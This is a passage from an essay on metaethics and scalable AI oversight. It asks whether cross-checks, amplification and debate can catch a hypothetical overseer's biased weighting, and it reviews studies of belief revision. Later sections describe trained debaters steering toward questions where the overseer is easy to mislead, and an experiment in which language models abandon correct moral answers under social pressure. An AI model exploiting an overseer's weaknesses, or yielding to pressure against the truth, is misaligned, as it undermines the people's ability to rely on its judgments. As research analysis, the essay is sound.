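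Street's constructivism takes the standard from the person's own judgments. Her 2006 paper, which presents her evolutionary argument against realism, gives an example very close to the relief case. A man who thinks that belonging to an out-group is a reason to treat someone worse is mistaken if he would no longer think so in reflective equilibrium, but if he still would, his judgment is correct for him. On this view, his reasons are whatever his judgments support when he tests them against one another, so reflective equilibrium settles what his reasons are instead of being a way to find them out.

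Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) explains the view with two simple creatures from a later paper by Street. One values only its survival, and the other values only its own death. Neither is wrong to value what it does, because neither has any other value to judge by. But the first creature makes an instrumental mistake if it unknowingly eats a poisonous plant. A creature with many values can also be mistaken in holding a value that its other values count against.

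Constructivism supports the defenders of coherence, because it holds that a value is mistaken only if it conflicts with the person's other values. If the overseer discounts the group but also believes that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, a thorough enough cross-check can find her error. If everything else she values supports 0.3, she is making no mistake, and neither is the coherent Caligula. Someone whose values are fully coherent has no value errors, so lock-in can't happen to her.

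Some constructivists would say that Caligula's values are mistaken. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), those who follow Kant think that an ideally coherent Caligula could not exist, whereas Street, who follows Hume, thinks he could. Kantians hold that the same moral conclusions follow from every valuer's standpoint. If so, an overseer who discounts the group must be inconsistent somewhere, and a perfect cross-check would reveal the inconsistency. Her rankings are consistent and her arithmetic is correct, so Kantians have to locate the inconsistency in what it means to value anything at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took Caligula as a reason to be a realist instead, because he thought only realism could support the conviction that torture is always and everywhere wrong.

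Greif doubts that Street's theory can identify the errors it allows. His example is Alex, who values both smoking and his long-term health. Suppose Alex knows that his other plans count decisively in favour of his health, but says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. He may be giving his health too little weight by his own standards, or he may have come to care less about it, in which case he is making no mistake. Greif sees nothing in the theory that could distinguish these two cases.

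Alex's later behaviour might help, for instance if he hides his cigarettes or regrets each one the next morning. But the relief overseer could respond similarly to a cross-check. When the tester points out that her discount conflicts with her view of suffering, she could stop believing that suffering is equally bad for everyone. By Street's standard, the check would have revealed that her discount was an error, and she would have responded by giving up the value that made it an error.

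The theory also has an odd consequence for people who do reform. Greif imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. If he had no relevant facts wrong at the time, and no strong values that counted against his racism, then on Street's account he had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan, and he is wrong to think now that he should never have joined. An overseer who gave up her discount after a real change of heart would likewise have to accept that 0.3 had been the right weight for her until then.

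Directly conflicting judgments cause a different problem. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges, with full awareness, both that she ought to choose soup over salad and that she ought to choose salad over soup. Street's view implies that she hasn't really made either judgment, so neither gives her a reason. But it would be strange to conclude that she has no reason to eat either. Similarly, if an overseer insisted with equal conviction that programme A ranks above B and that B ranks above A, there might be no fact about which one she ought to fund.

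### What an improved version of her would value

Idealizing accounts take the standard from what a person would value if she were improved, for example by having full information, a vivid imagination and plenty of time to think. Irving and Askell's target for an aligned AI system and Railton's account of what is good for a person both have this form. Ideal-observer theories are similar but use a single ideal judge for everyone. If they define that judge as impartial, they rule out 0.3 by definition.

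Hussain, in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, gives a general form that fits both constructivist and idealizing accounts. For a claim P about value,

P is true just because outcome O would result if subjects S followed procedure R in conditions C.

In the relief case, P could be "the group's suffering counts in full". S is the overseer, R is learning all the facts and considering every argument, C is having unlimited time, and O is her judging that P. A realist might agree that a fully informed overseer would settle on a weight of 1, but would think she'd do so because 1 is right, whereas on an idealizing account 1 is right because she would settle on it. Hussain suggests that most of us already think this way about the laws of cricket. The members of the Marylebone Cricket Club make something a law by voting for it, and they aren't trying to detect laws that existed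 before the vote.

This account allows for errors that can't be found by examining a person's present values. Suppose the overseer's values don't conflict, but she would drop her discount after living among the group for a year. An idealizer can say that 0.3 is already a mistake. A consistency check would miss it, so the tester would need to move her closer to the ideal, perhaps by arranging the year's stay, and see what changes.

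### Choosing the improvement

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has called an idealizing account something like his best guess about the nature of value. He has also set out several reasons why an idealized self can't have the authority that realists give to moral truth.

One problem is circularity, because somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement to the overseer. Full information is the most natural candidate, but she can't learn from facts alone how to trade closeness against impartiality. Choosing other improvements, such as calm, empathy or freedom from bias, already requires value judgments. She could rely on her own present view of what would improve her, but she may be torn about that too. Relying on it would also mean she could never be wrong about the procedure itself, even though some people would choose to stop inquiring early and keep their false beliefs.

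The overseer could instead judge her values by the view she would hold after being improved. This test is circular, and Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote held under the best voting system. It is also far too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about making paperclips, she would then approve of the brainwashing because it made her care about them.

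Even a sensible procedure may have several equally good endpoints. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would do the same to her. It isn't clear whether her idealized self has read it. The order of experiences might also matter. Given the same books, the overseer might settle on 1 if she read memoirs by members of the group before defences of loyalty, and on 0.3 if she read them in the reverse order.

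Carlsmith accepts that the endpoints could still agree on much. For example, he doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote his resources to eating bricks. Partial agreement could be enough to rank the relief programmes. If 95 out of 100 reasonable routes led the overseer to a weight above 0.4, the tester could rank A first without knowing which route was best, though someone would still have to decide which routes were reasonable.

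Longer reflection doesn't always make the result easier to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal of that world to anyone with a human brain, and Carlsmith wonders whether it has seen something precious or its values have gone wrong.

Carlsmith's remaining objection is that the account makes people too passive. Suppose the overseer should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. When she asks what to do, the only answer is "whatever you would do in this situation". She is already in that situation, so at some point she has to choose. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to adopt that self's values.

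If that is right, a forecast of what the overseer would think after long reflection is advice that she could consider and reasonably reject. The forecast may still help a developer decide whether to train a model on her rankings. If she would disown them after a month's thought, they are poor training data, whether or not a unique ideal version of her exists.

### Disagreeing about what to do

Expressivists think that calling a value mistaken expresses the speaker's own commitment rather than describing a fact. In Lenman's version, from *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), someone who says that torture is wrong expresses her unwillingness to accept any moral code for her community that permits torture. Gibbard thinks that people who disagree about values disagree about what to do.

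So when the tester calls 0.3 a mistake, she is rejecting it as a weight for relief officials to use. She can reject it for every official, no matter how coherent the official's values are, and even for a version of herself who grew up in the overseer's town and shared the discount. Expressivists who want to keep realist-sounding claims like this one are called quasi-realists.

On this account, a cross-check could not establish from a neutral standpoint that the overseer is wrong, but it could still give the two of them something to reason about. Lenman thinks even people who disagree profoundly almost always agree about a great deal else, and a check can show which of the overseer's other commitments count against her discount.

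Quasi-realists find it harder to explain self-doubt. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) describes the usual explanation, which comes from Simon Blackburn. On this account, someone who thinks she might be wrong worries that some improvement in her outlook would lead her to abandon the belief. In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan objects that this can't explain doubt about a value that would survive every improvement. If the overseer's discount is that stable, the account leaves her nothing to doubt, yet she can still say that the tester's equally stable weight of 1 is wrong. The tester can say the same about her discount, so each seems to have a guarantee against deep error that the other lacks.

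Blackburn answered that Egan had confused real improvements with changes that the person herself would recognise as improvements. Lenman suspects that this isn't enough. He stresses instead that people need a middle ground between smugness and having no confidence in their convictions, and that a quasi-realist can hold herself to the same standard of humility as everyone else. She also can't be certain that any particular one of her values would survive every improvement. This gives the overseer a reason to keep checking her discount. But if it really is stable, she could check forever without finding a reason to change it.

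### Three overseers with the same discount

The table compares three overseers who all give the group a weight of three-tenths. It assumes that the tester believes in equal weights and, in the realist's case, that this belief is correct. It covers only checks on an overseer's own judgments.

| Account | Inconsistent: she also believes equal harms count equally | Consistent, but she would drop the discount on reflection | Consistent, and she would keep the discount |
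|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Error. A check finds the conflict but not which belief is false. | Error. A consistency check misses it, and her change of mind would be some evidence of it. | Error. No check can find it. |
| Constructivism | Error if her other values count against the discount. A check can find it. | Error only if her present values already count against the discount. A wide enough check can then find it. | No error to find. |
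| Idealizing accounts | Error if her improved self would drop the discount and not the principle. A check finds only the conflict. | Error. A consistency check misses it, but guided reflection can find it. | No error to find. |
| Expressivism | Error, in the tester's view. A check finds a conflict that the overseer can see too. | Error, in the tester's view. Reflection would bring the overseer to agree. | Error, in the tester's view. No check will persuade the overseer. |

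The methods for comparing overseers need a single correct answer, and not every account of what makes a value mistaken provides one. Street could say that 0.3 is correct for one overseer and 1 for another. An expressivist would say that the two overseers really disagree, but about what to do.

### What is left to argue about

A realist and a constructivist can agree on every prediction about the overseer in the last column. Both expect her to pass all the checks and keep her discount for life. They disagree about whether she is making an error, and the disagreement is substantive because the realist believes in a moral fact that the constructivist denies. No cross-check could settle it, since they already agree on how every check would turn out.

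They also still have to decide whether to use her rankings. Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a related point in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. If communities used "good" for different properties, each might speak truly in its own language, but people would still have to decide what to do, such as whether to kill one person to save five.

Constructivism leaves that decision open too. As Greif explains, Street holds that a person's reasons depend on her own values, not on those of whoever is discussing her. So even if 0.3 is the correct weight for the overseer, a developer who values everyone's suffering equally may have conclusive reason not to train a model on her rankings, and a member of the group may have conclusive reason to resist them. Someone who adopted constructivism to stop worrying about lock-in would still have to worry about whose values the model should learn.

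On any of the four accounts, it also matters how many real overseers belong in the middle column and how many in the last. For a realist, these numbers determine how many errors reflection could remove, and for an idealizer, how many of the discounts are errors at all. We can't find them by defining "mistaken" more carefully, because they depend on what people do when they reflect and discover that two of their judgments conflict.

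## Which judgment to give up when two conflict

A contradiction shows that at least one of the relief overseer's judgments is wrong but not which one, so she can consistently give up either her discount or the principle that equal harms count equally. George Fitzhugh, a nineteenth-century American defender of slavery, faced a similar conflict and gave up equality. Cross-checking will improve her values only if she tends to drop the mistaken judgment rather than the sound one. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding which judgment to drop.

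### The drowning child

The best-known philosophical case of this kind comes from a paper Peter Singer published in 1972. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You could easily wade in and save the child, but you would ruin your clothes. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk on. Yet most people also think it is fine to spend a similar sum on things they don't need, even if an aid organisation could use it to save a child far away. That gives three claims that can't all be true:

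1. It is wrong to let the child in the pond die to save the cost of your clothes.
2. Letting a distant child die to save the same amount is morally no different.
3. It is not wrong to keep the money.

Singer gives up the third claim and concludes that we have a duty to give. Jan Narveson gives up the first. He thinks we are required to help people only if we agreed to or if we caused their trouble, so pulling the child out is admirable but not a duty.

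Other philosophers reject the second claim. *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification* (Fanselow, 2011) examines two of their arguments. Frances Kamm suggests that people who are free to pursue their own projects take on special duties to whatever is near them. Fanselow replies that building a house in California might give someone duties to the neighbours there, but can't explain why she would owe more to the people around her on a holiday in India. Michael Slote suggests that an act is wrong if it shows less empathy than a normal adult would have, and normal adults feel more for a child they can see. Fanselow replies that normal empathy is a poor standard because people who have it can do terrible things. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants turned a dial that they believed would give another person a 450-volt shock.

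### Five rules

The simplest rule, like the one Ellis and McBrayer defend, is to keep whatever you are surest of, even if that is the overseer's discount. Richard Brandt, while criticising reflective equilibrium, described a version that maximises a person's total confidence across all her beliefs. Its advice depends on how she divides those beliefs up. Suppose the overseer ranks B above A with confidence 0.9 and holds the principle with confidence 0.7, along with two other judgments that she accepts only because of the principle, at 0.5 each. Giving up the principle would lower her total by 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.7, and giving up the ranking would lower it by only 0.9, so she should keep the principle. But the principle also conflicts with her rankings of B above C and C above A. If she counts those as separate beliefs, at 0.9 each, keeping the principle would lower her total by 2.7, so she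 should keep the discount instead.

Fanselow's main objection to this rule is that it protects dogmatists. Someone who would give up any other belief to save one judgment can keep it whatever the evidence. He proposes that we ignore confidence and keep the belief that contributes most to the coherence of the whole set, by supporting other beliefs and helping to settle new questions. He imagines a man who weighed 200 pounds last week, thinks he has kept to his diet, and now reads 205 on a reliable scale. The man could decide that 205 is less than 200, but so many of his other beliefs depend on arithmetic that he should doubt his memory of the diet first.

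By this rule, the overseer should probably give up the discount, even if she is more confident in it than in the principle of equal harms. That principle supports her judgments about rich and poor, men and women, and patients she has never met, but the discount supports only judgments about one group. Fanselow applies the same reasoning to the pond case. If we deny that we must save the child, we have to deny any duty of easy rescue, and he thinks we would also have to deny any duty to help others. That would change our moral outlook more than Singer's conclusion would. Fanselow regards this as a strong case for giving more, but not a conclusive one.

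Fanselow's rule works less well if the overseer can amend the principle instead of dropping it. "Equal harms count equally, except for this group" still covers rich and poor, and men and women, so the amendment reduces the coherence of her beliefs only a little. To decide whether it reduces coherence more than giving up the discount would, she would have to measure coherence precisely, and Fanselow doubts that this is possible. She also can't measure it by adding up its parts. Suppose one set of beliefs scores 1 for consistency, 0.9 for how many questions it can settle and 0.01 for how well its beliefs support one another, and a second set scores 1, 0.45 and 0.45. The first has a slightly higher total, but Fanselow would call the second more coherent. Following the rule may also lead the overseer to keep the discount if she has built much of her outlook around closeness.

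If the overseer wrongly gives up the principle this year, nothing will conflict with her discount next year, and the discount will look justified. Fanselow closes this loophole by requiring her to count earlier beliefs that she had no good reason to abandon. A tester who follows this advice would keep a record of the overseer's past answers.

Some philosophers think general principles should win over judgments about cases. Lerner (2013) describes a version on which some general principles are self-evident and particular judgments usually aren't. Russ Shafer-Landau has suggested that holding a self-evident belief can be enough to justify rejecting every belief that competes with it. Under this rule, the overseer should keep "equal harms count equally" if it is self-evident to her. But "people owe more to their own" is also general, and she may find it just as obvious. Preferring principles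 doesn't settle the pond case either, because Singer relies on the principle that we should prevent something very bad when we can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance, and Narveson relies on a principle about consent and responsibility.

The opposite rule keeps judgments about cases. It explains a common objection to act utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness. Act utilitarianism seems to recommend that a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Most people would rather give up the theory than approve of the killing. Fanselow points out that no theory can be required to fit every intuition, because our intuitions sometimes conflict with one another. If equal weights are correct, this rule gives the relief overseer the wrong answer, because it keeps her ranking of B above A, which is a judgment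 about a case.

A tester could also give less weight to whichever judgment has the more suspect origin. This favours the principle if in-group bias produced the discount and the overseer agrees that such bias is misleading. But Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, warn that sweeping arguments of this kind tend to fail, because either the suspect influence isn't a main basis for the beliefs or it doesn't make them unjustified. They think narrower arguments can succeed. Even in the pond case, it is unclear which judgment to suspect. Distance may dull our sympathy for children we can't see, or the sight of a drowning child may make us overestimate what we owe.

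| Rule | Advice to the relief overseer | Advice about the drowning child |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what you are surest of | Keep the discount, if she is surer of it than of the principle | Depends on whether you are surer that you must rescue or that you may keep your money |
| Keep what adds most to coherence | Drop the discount, unless much of her outlook supports it | Keep the duty to rescue and give more |
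| Prefer general principles | Drop the discount, if equality is the principle she finds self-evident | Depends on whether you accept Singer's principle or Narveson's |
| Prefer particular cases | Keep the ranking and drop the principle | None, since you have firm judgments about both cases |
| Distrust suspect origins | Drop the discount, if she agrees that in-group bias misleads | Depends on whether distance or vividness distorts our judgment |

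An overseer who wants to keep her discount can therefore choose a rule that lets her. To object, the tester needs a reason to prefer another rule, and the fact that it removes the discount won't persuade her.

### What people do when they notice a conflict

Few people consult a rule when they revise their moral views. Experiments suggest that the judgment they give up can depend on which case they saw first.

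Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave trolley problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the trolley scored an average of 3.2 when it came first, but 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes a man, or drops him through a trapdoor, into the trolley's path. The rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. So people who saw the push first tended to judge diverting the trolley more like pushing, while those who saw the diversion first still mostly condemned the push. Neither training in philosophy nor instructions to reflect for at least 15 seconds reduced the effect, though the instructions roughly doubled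 the time people took.

The order of cases may also affect people's principles. An earlier experiment, described in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), ended with a question about the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect of saving others. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch first, but only 46% if they had seen the push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers were often choosing principles to justify verdicts they had already reached.

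That result did not replicate in the 2015 experiment, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first and 62% after seeing it second. So the evidence that order changes judgments about cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes philosophers' principles. There was still some sign that cases influence principles. Philosophers who had judged a case involving a push were less likely than those who had judged one involving a trapdoor to say that harming someone face to face is *better* than doing so impersonally (22% against 32%).

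A single case can also weaken people's belief in a principle. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel gave participants a dilemma in which almost everyone rejected the act that would do the most good. That verdict contradicted a utilitarian principle the participants otherwise strongly endorsed. Afterwards they believed the principle less, and the change persisted. If the relief overseer responded as these participants did, noticing that her ranking conflicts with equality might weaken her belief in equality. But people can also change their verdict about a case, as Barak-Corren and colleagues found when people considered the trolley and footbridge dilemmas together. The team remarked that researchers knew surprisingly little about how people reconcile conflicting moral judgments.

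We can't just ask people why they gave up one judgment rather than the other. In a Swedish study of choice blindness, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate moral statements, secretly reversed some of the statements, and asked them to explain their answers. Many people didn't notice the change and argued for the opposite of the view they had given. An overseer could likewise sincerely and fluently defend whichever judgment she happened to keep.

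### Whether careful reasoners would end up agreeing

If the choice of which judgment to drop didn't matter much in the long run, people who kept revising would end up with the same values. Two sets of computer simulations have tested whether they do.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model of reflective equilibrium to compare pairs of agents who had the same arguments and the same weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness, but different starting commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium. Both agents reached the same one in 648 of those pairs, or 27%.

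Agreement did increase in a weaker sense. The share of pairs with compatible views, meaning views that one person could hold together without contradiction, rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Agents also converged more when they gave more weight to having a simple theory that explained a lot. When they gave this the most weight, 34% of pairs reached the same equilibrium, compared with 15% when they gave it little weight and their starting commitments much more.

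Freivogel also tested the complaint that reflective equilibrium can justify anything, by running the model from all 2,186 possible starting positions in each of 30 artificial debates. In a typical debate, 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but they produced only 22 different sets of commitments. So coherence rules out most combinations of views. But in all 30 debates, every sentence under discussion appeared in some equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. If one of those sentences had been "B should rank above A", some agents would have accepted it and others rejected it. Freivogel suggests that people who found they disagreed this much would have reason to keep revising their views, but agents in the model never learn what the others think.

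These percentages don't measure how often real people would agree. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model across a wide range of settings and found that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights.

Agents who start from the same position can diverge if they resolve conflicts differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten agents who considered cases one at a time in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Each case was a string of yes-or-no features, and each agent's rule consisted of a central case and a limit on how far other cases could differ from it. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicted with her rule, she could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the limit or change the central case.

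Suppose her central case is YYYN and she accepts any case that differs from it in at most one feature. She then meets NYYY, which differs in two features, but she feels she should accept it. She could move her central case to NYYN or to YYYY, since NYYY is only one step from either. But the choice affects how she judges later cases. For example, she will accept NYNN if she moved to NYYN, which differs from it in one feature, and reject it if she moved to YYYY, which differs from it in three.

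When the ten agents started with different rules, they ended in nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but they still tended to drift apart as the number of intuitions grew, because each conflict gave them another choice. They came close to full agreement only when they also had the same way of handling conflicts, view of which features mattered most, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people had that much in common. They suspect that communities reach agreement by influencing one another, as courts do by following precedent. Precedent could also lead a group of overseers to agree, but it would do so equally well whether it set the weight at 0.3 or at 1.

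### Language models under pressure

A model acting as overseer may let whoever is questioning it decide which judgment it gives up. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models responded when told, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured a different answer. Some messages pushed a model from a wrong answer towards the right one, and others did the reverse. For moral questions, "right" meant the answer in ETHICS, a published question set that Kim and Flanigan treat as a reference point and not as moral truth.

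| Type of question | Right before any pressure | Changed a wrong answer under helpful pressure | Changed a right answer under harmful pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The models followed good advice somewhat more often than bad advice on factual questions, but about equally often on moral questions. Asking them to reason before answering raised the rates at which they followed good and bad moral advice to about 51%, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions lowered both rates to about 17%. If this pattern applies to an overseer model that gives the group a weight of 0.3, telling it that experts prefer 1 might correct the weight, but telling it that experts prefer 0.1 could easily make the error worse.

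However, the moral result may have a simpler explanation. Each question had two options, so a model would get 50% right by guessing, and these models got 50.3%. Every message in the comparison pushed a model away from its first answer. If those first answers were right only by chance, the questions a model got right would be much like the ones it got wrong, and we would expect it to change its mind equally often on both. This would be true even if the model had stable moral views that didn't match the answer key.

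Kim and Flanigan checked whether difficulty or ambiguity explained why the models gave in to harmful pressure more often on moral questions than on factual ones. When the models were highly confident, they abandoned 41.2% of their right moral answers and 19.3% of their right factual ones. The gap also remained on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed. But models can be confident and agree with each other without matching the answer key any better than chance, so these checks don't remove the problem. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3. To find out whether models can tell good moral pressure from bad, someone would have to repeat the experiment with questions that the models answer well above chance.

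## Whether breaking a question into parts exposes the values in it

Someone has to notice the relief overseer's discount before anyone can press her to give it up. If she ranks whole programmes by feel, her weight of 0.3 shows only in her preference for some programmes over others, and she may not know she uses it. Breaking the ranking into smaller questions can expose the weight, because at some point she has to say how much each person's harm counts.

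### The ranking as a tree

Suppose each programme prevents six weeks of illness per person. A tester asks three smaller questions instead of asking which programme should come first.

| Question | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would each programme spare? | Field records | A: 10 group members. B: 4 others. C: 5 group members and 2 others. |
| How severe is the harm? | Medical records | Six weeks of illness for everyone |
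| How much does a week of illness count? | The overseer | 0.3 for a group member, 1 for anyone else |

Multiplying the three answers for each kind of person and adding the results gives 10 × 6 × 0.3 = 18 for A, 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 for B, and 9 + 12 = 21 for C. The order is still B, C, A, but anyone can now see what produced it. The first two questions have ground truth, and a critic who accepts those answers can concentrate on the third.

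This works only if the tester separates the questions in the right places. If the tester merged the last two into "How bad is it when this person falls ill?", the overseer would answer 0.3 for a member of the group, and nobody could tell whether she had a false belief about the illness or cared less about the patient. The tester could also require the third answer to be the same number for everybody. The values would then be 60, 24 and 42, and the order would reverse to A, C, B. But the discount would have disappeared because equal weights were built into the form, much as they are built into the veil of ignorance by equal odds of being anyone.

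### Who answers the smaller questions

Making the weight explicit doesn't correct it. In amplification, assistants that think like the overseer answer the smaller questions, so they will also say 0.3. If she splits the third question further, for example into pain and lost work, they will give each part 0.3.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that most oversight methods of this kind assume one person can judge every part clearly and correctly, though experts may well disagree about some of them. They think decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. The third question is easier to understand than the full ranking, but this overseer is no more likely to judge it correctly.

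Amplification can also give her much more time to think, and she might change her mind. Paul Christiano, who first proposed amplification, and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed online whether AI systems could learn from an idealized person who reflects in safe and familiar surroundings. Another participant objected that real people in a situation may judge it better than idealized people reasoning from afar, and cited Hitchens, who changed his view of waterboarding only after undergoing it. Christiano answered that an idealized person who thinks an experience would improve her views can choose to have it. Dai added that she can wait until she knows how to have it safely, whereas real people often face strange situations unprepared, and the objector then withdrew the point.

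Their answer allows the relief overseer to spend a year living among the group, but only if she wants to. If she believes that people owe more to their own group, she may expect the year to weaken her loyalties and regard that as corruption rather than learning. Her present values would then keep her from the experience most likely to change them.

Christiano also distinguished two roles in amplification. Supervisors train the system to reason helpfully, and users ask it for what they want. Dai observed that Christiano's earlier account had put one person in both roles. Christiano replied that he usually pictured the supervisor as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The system would serve the user only if the supervisor wanted it to. Developers can train supervisors to have fewer faults, but they can't replace the users.

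The overseer's discount causes different harm depending on her role. If she is a user who asks for a ranking, a helpful system may give her one based on 0.3, though Christiano hoped that AI systems could also help people clarify what they really want. If she is a supervisor who answers questions such as "What should the system do for this user?", a system that learns from her may do less for users in the group.

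### An overseer who is sometimes wrong

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute describes how a debate could tolerate an overseer's mistakes without anyone knowing where they are. A procedure M splits a hard question into a tree of smaller ones, and a human, H, answers the smallest. M is too large to run in full, so two AI debaters argue about the answer, and H settles only the points that their argument reaches.

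The model assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. More exactly, if we draw a question x at random from some distribution μ, the probability that H answers it wrongly is no more than ε. The debate then has these rules:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, with R(x) = 1 for a marked question. The probability that a question drawn from μ is marked can't exceed ε.
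3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace H's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her claim survives.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her claim that withstands errors in any ε of the answers. Bob can mark the questions that H gets wrong and fill in the right answers, so a claim that survives everything Bob can do would also survive if H had made no mistakes.

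Bob couldn't write a rule covering every question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to mark each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff every time keeps the marking consistent, and testers can give him random questions to check that he doesn't mark too many.

### One premise in many branches

Suppose, for example, that μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice claims that a district lacks clean water. The overseer reads 25 separate water reports, and the majority of those readings decides the claim. If all 25 readings support Alice and Bob reverses ten, she still wins 15 to 10. Up to ten of the readings could therefore be wrong without anyone needing to find out which.

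The overseer's discount is a different kind of error. If the group's weight is a single question in the tree and every ranking uses the answer, the discount affects only one question in 1,000. When Alice claims that B should rank above A, Bob can defeat her by changing the 0.3 to 1. But if the overseer had answered 1 and Alice had claimed that A should rank above B, Bob could have defeated her by changing the 1 to 0.3. Since Bob can defeat either claim, the debate neither confirms the discount nor rules it out.

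Dai made a similar point in the comments. He replaced the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The questions that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of all the questions the oracle could answer, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them. Alice then can't establish whether the program stops unless she can prove it herself. Dai wasn't sure how relevant his analogy was, but it seems to fit well when the overseer states a weight only once.

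Now suppose that none of the questions in the tree asks for the weight. In 200 of the 1,000 questions, the overseer compares two particular programmes, and the discount reverses her answer every time. If equal weights are correct, she is wrong on 20% of the questions. Alice claims that programmes for the group should generally come last and appeals to the majority of the 200 comparisons. Bob can overwrite only ten, so Alice wins by 190 to 10. Irving's result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that at most 1% of the answers are wrong, but nothing in the debate would show that the assumption had failed.

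So the same discount can make the overseer wrong on 0.1% or 20% of the questions, depending on how someone wrote them. Alice could try to protect a weight of 1 by supporting it with so many separate judgments, such as those about newborns and patients with dementia, that Bob couldn't overwrite enough of them. This would bring the coherence argument into the debate, but an overseer who believes in closeness could support 0.3 with just as many judgments.

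### Where the error rate comes from

Irving raises a further difficulty about μ, which could describe the questions people normally receive or those that trained debaters put to them. If only 1% of an overseer's ordinary questions concern the disfavoured group, but debaters learn to steer towards those questions because she is easy to mislead there, the questions might make up half of what she sees in debates. Her error rate could then be 1% on ordinary questions and 50% in debates. Developers can learn what debaters ask by watching them, but they still have to assume that her error rate is low enough.

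Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when so many questions have no ground truth. Irving suggested using larger and more expert teams. He also suggested that developers could increase ε until the system stopped making progress on some task, such as safety research, and then reduce it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

That procedure finds the largest error rate that developers can practically guard against, but it doesn't measure how often the overseer is wrong. If they can guard against a 1% error rate and her discount makes her wrong on 20% of questions, they will choose 1% and get the mistaken ranking.

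Irving hopes to use other means to deal with errors whose location people already know. A developer who thinks the discount is wrong could stop sending the overseer questions about the group. But the developer would have found the error by making a value judgment, without any help from the debate.

### Good judges and bad ones

Debaters also learn which arguments persuade the overseer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies the strengths of good judges and the weaknesses of bad ones. If the relief overseer prefers speeches about loyalty to hearing that she is biased, the debaters will learn to give those speeches.

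Irving and Askell suggest, only as an intuition, that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Majority voting has such a threshold, at an accuracy of one half. But for debate, there might be a large region between the abilities at which it fails and those at which it works. The threshold might also differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The relief overseer could be far above it for questions about wells and far below it for questions about the group.

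They would like to identify good judges without ground truth, but they would need ground truth to test any method of doing so. For racial bias, they propose a partial solution, which is to repeat Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study with a short debate before each decision. An argument that relied on what an applicant's name implied might look so obviously racist that some judges would stop discriminating. Nobody would have to know which applicants deserved an interview, because most people agree that the name shouldn't matter.

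A tester could do the same with the relief overseer by measuring her weight with a swap test before and after she judges a series of debates. If it moved from 0.3 towards 1, debate would be reducing the discount, and if it fell to 0.2, debate would be increasing it. The tester would still be assuming that ethnicity shouldn't matter. Unlike the employers in the original study, the judges would know they were taking part in an experiment.

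### Checking an answer piece by piece

Experiments on factual questions give some idea of how well people can use smaller questions to answer a harder one. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted an imperfect AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it. They suggested that participants did well partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

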